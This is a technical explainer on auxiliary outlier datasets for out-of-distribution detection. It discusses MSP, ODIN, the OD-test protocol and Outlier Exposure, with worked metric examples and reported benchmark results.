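# Auxiliary outlier datasets for out-of-distribution detection, and how much of the real world they cover

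## What an outlier dataset is used for, and what covering the real world would mean

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model does not come from the same distribution as its training data. A classifier assigns every input to one of its known categories, so a medical classifier will label a scan of an unfamiliar disease as one of the diseases it was trained to recognise. An OOD detector flags such inputs so that a person or a more cautious procedure can take over. Many designers build their detectors using an outlier dataset, which is a collection of examples from outside the known categories. How much this helps in practice depends on how well the dataset represents the outliers a deployed system will encounter, and sceptics think it can represent only a small fraction of those outliers.

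### From classifier to detector

Take a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as airplane, bird, dog and truck, and show it a photograph of an apple. The network computes ten numbers f₁, …, f₁₀, known as logits, one for each class. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f₁₀))

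The probabilities add up to one and no class stands for "none of these", so the classifier has to label the apple as a bird, a truck or another known class. A detector adds a score, a number that should differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a threshold at which the system treats the classifier's answer as unreliable. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is still the usual baseline. MSP is the largest of the ten probabilities, and a low value marks the input as suspect. It is a post-hoc detector, meaning that it works on a finished classifier without changing it. *DOS* (2023), which introduces a method for picking useful outliers, gives the common rule of setting the threshold so that about 95% of in-distribution data passes.

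This is imperfect because classifiers are often confident on unfamiliar inputs. The exponential in the softmax is part of the reason. If one logit is 3 and the other nine are 0, the top probability is 0.69; raising that logit to 5 increases the top probability to 0.94. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%.

A classifier only has to learn features that separate its training classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only to separate cats from dogs. The model may confidently classify an airplane as one of the two if the airplane shares the feature that tells them apart, because it didn't need to learn what cats or dogs look like in general to separate the two.

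A network does not become less confident just because an input is far from its training data, either. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks of ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies one linear formula in each. If an input is scaled up far enough, it enters a region that it never leaves. There the logits grow steadily, at different rates for different classes, so the gap between the largest and the rest widens without limit and the top probability tends to 1. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness.

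### What counts as an outlier

The apple belongs to a class that is not among the model's labels. Researchers call this a semantic shift. A blurred or cartoon dog is a covariate shift, in which the appearance changes but the class stays the same. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats the blurred dog as in-distribution, so a detector that flags it has made a mistake.

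Benchmarks also divide outliers into near-OOD, which closely resemble the known classes, and far-OOD, which do not. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put photographs of other objects in the near group and digits, textures and scenery in the far group. The criteria for the two groups vary. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, defined near-OOD by semantic shift alone and far-OOD by semantic shift plus an obvious covariate shift. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, the later version groups datasets by how badly existing detectors do on them, so "near" means hard to detect. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds a still harder "adjacent" case, in which the known and unknown classes may be different expressions on the same face.

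Open-set recognition has nearly the same aim as OOD detection but calls the known classes the closed set and everything else the open set. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the two fields had developed largely separately. They differ mainly in where the unknown examples used for testing come from. Open-set researchers usually hold back some classes of one dataset, while OOD researchers use a different dataset.

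### Training, selection and testing

Collected outliers can be used for training, selection or testing. An auxiliary outlier set is used in training. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Outlier Exposure (OE), which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on collected outliers. Validation outliers are used for selection, which means choosing settings, thresholds or checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training). Test outliers are used to evaluate the finished detector.

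A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that produces artificial examples and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator can also be used to detect outliers, but how well it does so varies between checkpoints, so the choice of checkpoint matters a good deal. OpenGAN (2021) uses real outliers to choose the discriminator.

The same outliers must not be used for more than one of these purposes. If apples appear as outliers in both training and the test, the detector has only learned to recognize one more class, and its score doesn't measure how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues report that the training and test outliers in the first OpenOOD shared categories, which turned the exercise into ordinary supervised classification. Their revised benchmark keeps the categories separate. For CIFAR-10, it also reserves 1,000 images from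 20 categories for validation and leaves those categories out of the test.

Overlap between selection and testing is easier to miss, because the detector never trains on the outliers. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, presented ODIN, which refines MSP with two adjustable parameters. For each outlier dataset, they held out 1,000 images, tried 10 values of one parameter with 21 of the other, and kept the best of the 210 combinations. They then reported the error on the remaining images from the same dataset, so the detector was tested on the kind of outlier it had been tuned on. They add that the choice of tuning outliers seems to make little difference for ODIN. It can make a large difference for other detectors. Li and colleagues took a detector that measures distance in a network's internal features and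 kept only the 32 feature directions best suited to one outlier dataset. Detection improved on that dataset but got much worse on two others.

In the 2018 OE paper, Hendrycks and colleagues required the training outliers to be disjoint from the test outliers, and they removed every CIFAR image from their auxiliary set of web images. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) nevertheless presents OE as allowing partial overlap with the test outliers, and rejects such overlap as unfair.

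### Two measures, one with two meanings

The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is computed by pairing every in-distribution photograph with every outlier. It is the fraction of pairs in which the classifier has higher confidence, measured by its top probability, on the in-distribution photograph. Suppose the top probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 for four in-distribution photographs and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for three outliers, which makes 12 pairs. The first three photographs score higher than all three outliers, giving 9 correct pairs, and the fourth scores higher than two of them, giving 2 more. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or 91.7%. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%.

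AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenery an average top probability of 72%, but MSP still reached an AUROC of 95% because most CIFAR-10 images scored higher. The result varies greatly with the choice of test outliers and the network. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an average of 89.3% for MSP on CIFAR-10 with a wider range of outliers.

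FPR95 measures a detector's false positive rate at one strict threshold, but papers differ on which class counts as positive, and this can mislead readers. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, treat OOD inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the outliers, then report the share of in-distribution inputs it wrongly flags. Liang and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of these inputs, then report the share of outliers it also accepts. This second convention is still in use, for instance in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

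With only seven images, 95% of the outliers or of the photographs has to mean all of them. Catching all three outliers requires flagging every image that scores 0.6 or below, including the photograph at 0.4, so the false-alarm rate is 1 in 4, or 25%. Passing all four photographs requires accepting every image that scores 0.4 or above, including the outlier at 0.6, so the error rate is 1 in 3, or 33%. The two conventions give different error rates for the same detector and images, but the same AUROC.

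Neither measure accounts for how rare outliers are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD and the FPR95, on the 2018 definition, is 10%, the system raises about 999 false alarms to catch nine or ten outliers.

### The coverage objection

A training loss is an average over examples, so two detectors that behave identically on every training example have the same loss, even if only one of them is right elsewhere. An auxiliary outlier set therefore constrains the detector only where it has examples, and a deployed system will receive inputs where the set has none. Liang and colleagues made a related point in 2017, noting that OOD examples can be "infinitely many" and calling retraining on them intractable.

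Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, put the objection into mathematics. They derive an upper bound on a detector's error in use, which in outline reads:

error in use ≤ training error + reducible error + distribution-shift error + terms for model complexity and sample size

Training pushes the first two terms towards zero. The third term, the distribution-shift error, concerns all the detectors that do as well as possible on the known classes and the auxiliary set together. It measures how far the worst of them departs, on real-world inputs, from a detector that is ideal on those inputs. Further training on the same set does not change this term, but adding new classes of outlier either lowers it or leaves it unchanged. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Yao and colleagues found that a detector trained with ten classes of outlier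 recognised only part of the unfamiliar region, and one trained with a thousand did better.

The bound, though, describes the worst detector compatible with the data, and the detector that training produces may be far better. The bound therefore shows that a detector can fail on inputs away from its training outliers, but not how often real detectors do. It also doesn't establish what an outlier set should cover, and people who argue about coverage do not always mean the same thing by it.

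The most demanding sense of coverage is **all possible inputs**, and no dataset comes close to it. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible images. The web collection that Hendrycks and colleagues drew on for their outliers holds 80 million images, roughly one in 10⁷³⁹⁰ of those possible.

But ordinary classifiers can work well after training on an even smaller fraction of possible images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier misclassified only about 5% of 10,000 images it had never seen. Natural images share a lot of structure, and networks learn enough of it to handle new cases. Detectors can also do this. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a classifier of house numbers to natural photographs as outliers, and it could then detect emojis and letters of the alphabet. This was not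 a hard case, since the classifier's average AUROC was already 98.0% before it saw any outliers.

Theoretical results are consistent with this. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that OOD detection is impossible to learn in several settings, but note that some of the conditions behind these proofs may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider a learner that sees no outliers. Such a learner fails in general, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because any finite sample is consistent with too many possibilities. It can succeed if the two kinds of input are separated by more than a known distance τ. No outlier can then lie within τ of a training example, so the detector can accept every input that close and flag the rest. It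 never accepts an outlier, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as training examples accumulate. The number of examples needed may be enormous, so this result hardly explains why practical detectors work, but it shows that detection can succeed with no coverage of outliers if the data have the right structure.

All possible inputs matter only when someone is searching for an input that defeats the detector. Hein and colleagues trained networks to make low-confidence predictions on noise images, but still found similar images on which the networks made high-confidence predictions.

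Covering **the inputs likely in deployment** is what matters to most users, but it is hard to check in advance. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a detector that can use few or many outliers, notes that it is hard to find training outliers that fully represent those met in use. Good test results can also hide a lack of coverage. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, attribute much of OE's success on small benchmarks to auxiliary outliers that lie close to the test outliers in the network's feature space. Removing duplicate images or shared categories does not rule out this closeness.

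An outlier set can also cover **the region close to the known classes**, where a detector has the least room for error. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it images of dogs. A detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped. Outliers from this region can be disproportionately useful. In a simplified mathematical model, *ATOM* (2020) shows that outliers on all sides of the known data greatly reduce the amount of in-distribution data needed for a robust detector. A set that is rich in one of these senses can be poor in another. For example, millions of assorted web photographs may represent most of what a phone camera will capture but include hardly any images close to the known classes of a garden-bird classifier.

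Detectors generalise to some extent beyond the outliers they are trained on, so it matters how far. Measuring this requires test outliers from a source that was not used to train or select the detector. It cannot be measured by counting the images in the outlier dataset.

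## Testing a detector on outliers it was not built with: the three-dataset test of 2018

Much of the early work on deep networks used outliers from a single source both to build a detector and to test it. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, argued that this made detectors look far more reliable than they were. The paper, first posted in September 2018, also describes OD-test, a procedure that adds a third dataset.

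### Tuning a detector on its own test outliers

ODIN, the refinement of MSP described earlier, is a mild case of the habit. It divides every logit by a temperature T before computing the softmax. With a large T, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which tends to be wider for familiar images. ODIN also shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability. This shift tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of outliers, making the two groups easier to separate.

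Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε separately for each outlier dataset, so, as *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, they had one value of ε per dataset. A deployed detector has to use a single value for all inputs. On patches cut from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a network trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 34.7% of the outliers with MSP and 4.3% with ODIN. ODIN was tuned on other patches from the same collection, though the advantage may be small, since Liang and colleagues found that the choice of tuning outliers hardly mattered.

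Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tuned more heavily. They changed the classifier's training loss to

average over known images of −log p(correct class) + β × average over outliers of KL(uniform ‖ p)

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the predicted probabilities p are from equal probabilities for all classes, so the term penalises confidence on outliers. The weight β sets the strength of this penalty. One version used outliers from a real dataset, and the other used a GAN that generated images near the edge of the known data while the classifier was learning.

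Lee and colleagues accurately describe the GAN version as trained on in-distribution data alone, but they used real outliers to choose its settings. They set aside 1,000 images from each outlier dataset and used them to choose among 21 values of β, two batch sizes and three learning rates, up to 126 combinations. They reported the best test result for each method. A user without a sample of the outliers the detector would face couldn't have chosen settings this way.

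The same paper gives early evidence that testing a detector only on the kind of outliers used to train it can make it look much better than it is. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, as its real outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of SVHN images it detected rose from 13.7% to 99.8%. The share fell from 13.6% to 9.9% on Tiny ImageNet and from 14.0% to 10.5% on LSUN, a collection of scenes.

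When Lee and colleagues swapped the two datasets and trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 as outliers, detection rose from below 50% to 100% on both Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. Whether training on outliers carries over to other outlier datasets therefore depends heavily on which datasets are paired, and testing a single pair can't show this.

### How OD-test works

OD-test starts from a source dataset, which plays the part of the in-distribution data, and a pool of outlier datasets. The procedure has four steps:

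1. Train whatever the method needs on the source's training images. This leaves a family of possible detectors, which may differ in a single threshold or in millions of network weights.
2. Take one outlier dataset and choose the member of the family that best separates it from the source's validation images.
3. Fix that detector and measure its accuracy at separating the source's test images from a different outlier dataset.
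4. Repeat with other choices of the two outlier datasets, and average the results.

For MSP, step 1 trains an ordinary classifier and step 2 picks a threshold, so the outliers in step 2 are validation outliers. A binary classifier that learns "source or not source" is trained entirely in step 2, so the same images serve as its auxiliary outlier set. In both cases, the outliers in step 3 come from a different dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues adopted a similar rule for OE later in 2018, and OpenGAN (2021) used the three-dataset protocol.

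Shafaei and colleagues gave familiar images and outliers equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. They used seven image datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Values per image | Classes | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 784 | 10 | Source and outliers |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing | 784 | 10 | Source and outliers |
| NotMNIST | Printed letters | 784 | 10 | Outliers only |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 3,072 | 10 | Source and outliers |
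| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 3,072 | 100 | Source and outliers |
| Tiny ImageNet | Photographs | 12,288 | 200 | Source and outliers |
| STL10 | Photographs | 27,648 | 10 | Source and outliers |

Uniform and Gaussian random noise brought the number of outlier sources to nine. Shafaei and colleagues tested each method on 308 combinations of three datasets. For comparison, they also ran the conventional evaluation on 46 pairs of datasets, using the same outlier dataset to build and test each detector.

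The detectors came from several traditions. Most relied on one of two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 or ResNet-50:

- **Scores from a classifier's outputs:** MSP, ODIN, a support vector machine (SVM, a simple trainable classifier) applied to the logits, and OpenMax, which replaces the softmax with a version that includes an "unknown" probability.
- **Uncertainty estimates:** MC-Dropout, which averages seven predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and DeepEnsemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks.
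- **Models of the source images:** nearest-neighbour distances to the training images, the error of an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it), and PixelCNN++, which estimates how probable an image is.
- **Direct classification:** a binary classifier trained on source images against outliers.

### How the detectors did

The binary classifier separated the source images from its training outliers almost perfectly. When the outliers came from a third dataset, its average accuracy was 68% with both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Half of that score comes from source images, so if the classifier still accepted nearly all of them, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

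Shafaei and colleagues found that the more freedom a method had to adapt to the outliers used in building it, the more the two-dataset evaluation overstated its accuracy. Such an evaluation can mislead a designer about which detector is better, as well as about how good each one is. It would favour the binary classifier, whose near-perfect score on two datasets was a poor guide to how it would handle anything new.

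Methods with little freedom to fit the outlier data were also unreliable. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but the methods' average accuracies there were only about 60% to 78%. MC-Dropout and DeepEnsemble did worse than the simple SVM on the logits. PixelCNN++ fell below chance in some settings, perhaps because its probability estimates are accurate only near its training data.

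Detection was much easier on small images. The autoencoder was nearly perfect with MNIST as the source, and nearest-neighbour distances matched or beat the other methods on the low-dimensional datasets. Much of the published evidence for newer detectors came from such datasets, where older techniques left little room for improvement.

Both image size and the variety of the source dataset affected difficulty, since more variety makes it harder to tell what is unfamiliar. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images at the same resolution, yet every method except the nearest-neighbour one was considerably less accurate with 100 classes than with 10. Better classification didn't reliably improve detection. MSP, ODIN and the SVM on the logits all did better on average with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 classified images more accurately.

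### Why the binary classifier failed

A binary classifier can lower its training loss by using any difference that separates the two datasets, whether in what the images show, their backgrounds, their brightness or how they were resized. A network could distinguish MNIST digits from photographs just by checking for a black border. It would then mistake a FashionMNIST shirt, which also sits on a black background, for a digit.

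The way an outlier dataset is prepared can also change the result considerably. Liang and colleagues made two outlier sets from Tiny ImageNet, one by cropping small patches and the other by shrinking whole images. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN accepted 17.3% of the patches and 44.3% of the shrunken images as in-distribution. Both sets came from the same photographs, although a patch shows less of the object. A network trained directly on one of these sets could learn to detect traces of cropping or shrinking that have nothing to do with the object's class.

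A flexible model can fit such quirks because it has millions of weights to adjust. The outliers used to build an MSP detector affect only its threshold, and the score comes from a classifier that never saw them. The detector can't learn that black borders mean "familiar", so its accuracy changes less when the outliers change, but it also can't learn anything useful from them.

The 68% is therefore strong evidence against training a binary classifier on one narrow outlier dataset, but much weaker evidence against auxiliary outliers in general. Each classifier in the test was trained on a single outlier dataset, which for some was only random noise. The classifiers also weren't trained to tell the source's own classes apart, whereas those of Lee and colleagues were.

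Shafaei and colleagues had a broader objection to training on outliers. They considered adding a "none" class to a classifier, but thought it would be difficult to decide what belongs in it, capture its diversity with a finite sample, and make the model complex enough to represent that diversity. They say they are assuming that this strategy isn't viable, and OD-test doesn't include an experiment with a large, mixed outlier set that could settle the question. They advise using the most varied outliers available, with a method that is unlikely to overfit to them.

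Lee and colleagues' results fit this advice. Varied photographs worked well as training outliers for house numbers, but swapping the two worked badly. House numbers are also a narrower category to recognise, so the variety of the outliers may not fully explain the difference.

### Nine hand-picked sources of outliers

OD-test measures transfer between a handful of public datasets, which Shafaei and colleagues selected from data collected for other purposes. Its average weights Gaussian noise and CIFAR-100 equally, although few deployed systems receive noise as often as photographs. The confidence intervals on its 308 results don't show how a detector would do on a new source of outliers, because the results reuse the same nine sources.

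Shafaei and colleagues seem to have separated the datasets less strictly than they could have, judging by the number of combinations. Six source datasets with eight possible outlier partners each make 48 pairs, and they used 46. They presumably left out the two pairs that combine CIFAR-10 and STL10, because these datasets share nine of their ten classes. If they allowed every ordered choice of two outlier datasets for each source, the total is exactly 308. Some runs would then have built a detector with uniform noise and tested it on Gaussian noise, or built an MNIST detector with CIFAR-10 and tested it on STL10. Such tests are too easy because the test outliers are new images but hardly a new kind of outlier.

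Other combinations are arguably too hard. Tiny ImageNet contains dogs and cats, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, and OD-test counts it as a mistake when a CIFAR-10 detector accepts them. Shafaei and colleagues define even an unseen viewpoint of a known object as out of distribution. A benchmark that tests only for semantic shift, such as OpenOOD v1.5, would count accepting the dog as correct. Some of the low accuracies on photographs may come from this difference in definitions.

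The choice of threshold also affects the scores. Suppose a classifier gives familiar images top probabilities above 0.7, noise below 0.3, and photographs of unknown objects about 0.5. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 separates the familiar images from noise perfectly, but 0.4 accepts all the unknown objects and 0.6 rejects them all. This detector can therefore score 50% or 100% on OD-test, although its AUROC on the unknown objects is 100% in both cases. The penalty is fair to a designer who sets thresholds with outliers, but less fair to one who follows the common rule of accepting 95% of in-distribution data, which needs no outliers.

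A detector with a good OD-test score can still do poorly on some kinds of outliers. ODIN barely improved on MSP when Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as outliers. ODIN accepted 81.1% of those images, against 84.1% for MSP, while on Tiny ImageNet patches it cut the same network's error from 72.9% to 22.7%. An average over many datasets can hide such a weakness if most of the outliers in the pool are easy to detect.

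A detector can also fail on one kind of outlier even if it does well on a very similar kind. *In or Out?* (2023) recommends running ImageNet detectors on 17 sets of simple artificial images and counting the sets on which the error rate exceeds 10%. Some detectors mostly passed on images of a single colour but failed completely on black ones, which a camera with a covered lens could easily produce.

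A poor OD-test score is more informative than a good one. If a detector fails when the outliers change from one public dataset to another, its designer has no reason to trust it on whatever inputs a deployed system receives. A good score rules out only the crudest dependence on the outliers used to build the detector, so the designer still needs to test it on outliers that resemble those expected in use.

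## Outlier Exposure: training a classifier to be unsure about collected outliers

In December 2018, three months after OD-test appeared, Hendrycks and colleagues trained detectors on large, mixed sets of outliers. This mostly worked, though Shafaei and colleagues had assumed it would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues took an ordinary classifier, continued its training with a penalty for confidence on outliers, and used its top probability as the detection score, as MSP does. They didn't train a separate network to tell known images from unknown ones.

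### The training objective

Outlier Exposure (OE) minimises

average over known images of −log p(correct class) + λ × average over outliers of H(U; p)

Here p is the list of K class probabilities that the network gives an image, U is the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/K, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. H is the cross-entropy:

H(U; p) = −(log p₁ + … + log p_K) / K

The cross-entropy is smallest when all K probabilities are equal, and its value is then log K. It always exceeds the KL divergence in the loss of Lee and colleagues by log K, so the two penalties have the same gradient. OE differed in its training outliers, which came from a far larger and more varied collection, and in its test, which used outliers from other sources.

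Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The penalty is

H = −(ln 0.91 + 9 × ln 0.01) / 10 ≈ 4.15

and its minimum is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. To see what training does about the difference, write the penalty in terms of the logits. Since log p_k = f_k − log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f₁₀)), the penalty equals log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f₁₀)) minus the average logit. Its derivative with respect to f_i is p_i − 1/10, which is 0.81 for the top class and −0.09 for each of the others. A small step of gradient descent on the logits therefore lowers the top one and raises each of the other nine by a ninth as much.

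This penalty can stay high even when the top probability is low. If the network gives two classes a probability of 0.46 each and the other eight 0.01 each, the top probability halves but the penalty only falls to 3.84, because the logarithm makes the eight tiny probabilities count heavily. This may be why Hendrycks and colleagues found that H(U; p) was a better detection score than the top probability for networks trained with OE. With Tiny ImageNet as the known data, switching to H(U; p) cut the average FPR95 from 14.0% to 7.5%.

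On known images, the classification term instead rewards confidence in the correct class. The same weights process both known images and outliers, so the network can satisfy both terms only if it learns features that separate the two.

Density models such as PixelCNN++ have no classes to be unsure about. Their detection score is the negative log-likelihood (nll), which is high for improbable images. For these models, OE compares a known image with an outlier and applies a margin loss:

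max{0, number of pixels + nll(known image) − nll(outlier)}

The loss is zero once the outlier's nll exceeds the known image's by at least one unit per pixel, or 1,024 for a 32-by-32 image. If the known image has an nll of 3,000 and the outlier 3,500, the gap is 500 and the loss is 1,024 − 500 = 524. The loss depends only on this gap, so it doesn't fix the likelihood of either image.

### The experiments of 2018

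Hendrycks and colleagues used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images that its creators later withdrew, to train classifiers for SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Classifiers for Tiny ImageNet and Places365, which has photographs of 365 kinds of scene, required higher-resolution outliers. These came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, after removing the images in the thousand-class version of ImageNet. For text classifiers, the outliers were sentences from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

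They set λ early on, using separate validation outliers made from random noise and corrupted copies of known images. Examples include two photographs averaged together, a photograph cut into 16 pieces and shuffled, and one with inverted colours. Anyone with a training set can make such images, so this step requires no knowledge of what inputs the detector will receive. They chose 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, which left classification accuracy almost unchanged. They then used the same settings for every test set, unlike ODIN and the GAN method of Lee and colleagues, whose settings varied by test set.

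The table gives averages over all the test sets for each kind of known data. FPR here is the share of known inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers, or 90% for the three text datasets.

| Known data | FPR, MSP | FPR, with OE | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
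| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (questions) | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (film reviews) | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

An appendix gives a slightly better result for SST, 25.3%. It probably comes from a run that used books from Project Gutenberg as outliers instead of Wikipedia, since the AUROC beside it matches the one reported for that run.

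Ten rounds of fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training the network with outliers from the start instead lowered the error rate to 4.26% and the FPR95 to 6.15%. Hendrycks and colleagues used fine-tuning for most experiments because training from scratch takes longer and sometimes needs more memory.

They also trained a classifier with the "none" class that Shafaei and colleagues had doubted, using the same kind of outliers. They report that it detected outliers less well than a classifier trained towards equal probabilities, but they give no figures. This partly supports the doubt, though changing the training target improved detection while still using outliers.

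OE also did much better than artificial outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier alongside a GAN, using the code of Lee and colleagues with its default settings, and so without the tuning that had helped the GAN method in its original paper. The classifier's average AUROC was 89.6%, against 88.1% for plain MSP, but its FPR95 was worse, at 37.3% against 32.3%. Fine-tuning the same network with OE raised the AUROC to 97.2% and lowered the FPR95 to 11.8%.

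A PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 15.8%, far below chance. Fine-tuning with the margin loss raised the AUROC to 75.8%, but the detector still wrongly flagged 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images when set to catch 95% of the house numbers.

### Gains and failures behind the averages

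The CIFAR-100 average in the table covers eight test sets, three of which are artificial: two kinds of random noise and a set of computer-drawn blobs. OE cut the mean FPR95 from 50.4% to 13.8% on those three, but only from 70.0% to 53.3% on the five sets of photographs. The mean across all eight fell from 62.7% to 38.5%, a larger improvement than OE achieved on photographs alone. With photographs as the outliers, the detector still wrongly flags about half of all familiar images, which is too many for it to be ready for use.

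The gain almost vanished for some of the closest outliers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes, but some are similar, such as truck in CIFAR-10 and pickup truck in CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as test outliers, AUROC went from 75.4% to 75.7%. With Places365 as the known data and 69 other kinds of scene as outliers, FPR95 went from 87.3% to 87.5%. But OE did help when CIFAR-10 was the known data and CIFAR-100 supplied the outliers. AUROC rose from 87.9% to 93.3%, perhaps because ten classes leave more room around them than a hundred do.

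Some of the best results may be partly due to a shortcut. After OE, the Tiny ImageNet detector had an FPR95 of 0.4% on house numbers and on both collections of scenes. Tiny ImageNet's photographs are cropped tightly around an object, and most of the test photographs are not, so the network could have learned to recognise the cropping. The FPR95 was 11.6% on photographs from other ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues cropped in the same way where they could. Those classes are also closer in content to Tiny ImageNet, so it is hard to tell whether the cropping or the content explains the higher rate. However, Shafaei and colleagues' binary classifier had shown that a network can readily exploit such differences between datasets.

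### What makes a good outlier set

Hendrycks and colleagues reported several smaller experiments on the choice of outliers, some of them in a sentence or two and without figures.

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" reports that realistic outliers worked much better than outliers made by adding noise to the known images. With the noisy images, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting any other kind of outlier.

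The variety of the training outliers also mattered. CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier when used as the training outliers. The researchers also tried the reverse, training a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on how many of the flagged inputs really are outliers. Their tests had one outlier for every five known images, so a detector that guesses gets about 17%.

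| Training outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None (MSP) | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Ten classes therefore gave about three fifths of the improvement from the web collection, and going beyond 50 classes barely helped. The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of variety from that of size. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so if the runs used all of them, the number of images grew in proportion to the number of classes.

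Another of their findings is better evidence that variety is what counts. They cut the web collection to 50,000 images with negligible loss in detection. The CIFAR-100 training set also has 50,000 images, yet results with CIFAR-100 classes levelled off around 85%. The main experiments often used only about 1% of the web collection, or some 800,000 images, because fine-tuning was brief.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, 2022) found that the outlier set can be very small. On an anomaly-detection benchmark built from ImageNet, ordinary binary classifiers trained to separate normal images from relatively few random natural images outperformed the best specialised detectors. A single well-chosen outlier image was enough for an AUROC of 79.3%. Binary classifiers did very badly in OD-test, but OD-test moved from one narrow dataset to another, whereas the anomalies in this benchmark are themselves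 natural photographs, so random photographs are a fair sample of them. One-class methods, which learn mainly what normal images have in common, depended less on the choice of outliers.

A good outlier set also has to be reasonably close to the known data. For text, Hendrycks and colleagues made the Wikipedia sentences look more like the known data, and detection improved significantly. They suggest that without this step, the network can rely on superficial cues.

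They then gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network. This improved detection of the hardest test outliers but slightly worsened detection of noise. Near misses alone are therefore not enough for an outlier set, because they don't fully teach the network to reject inputs that resemble nothing, such as noise.

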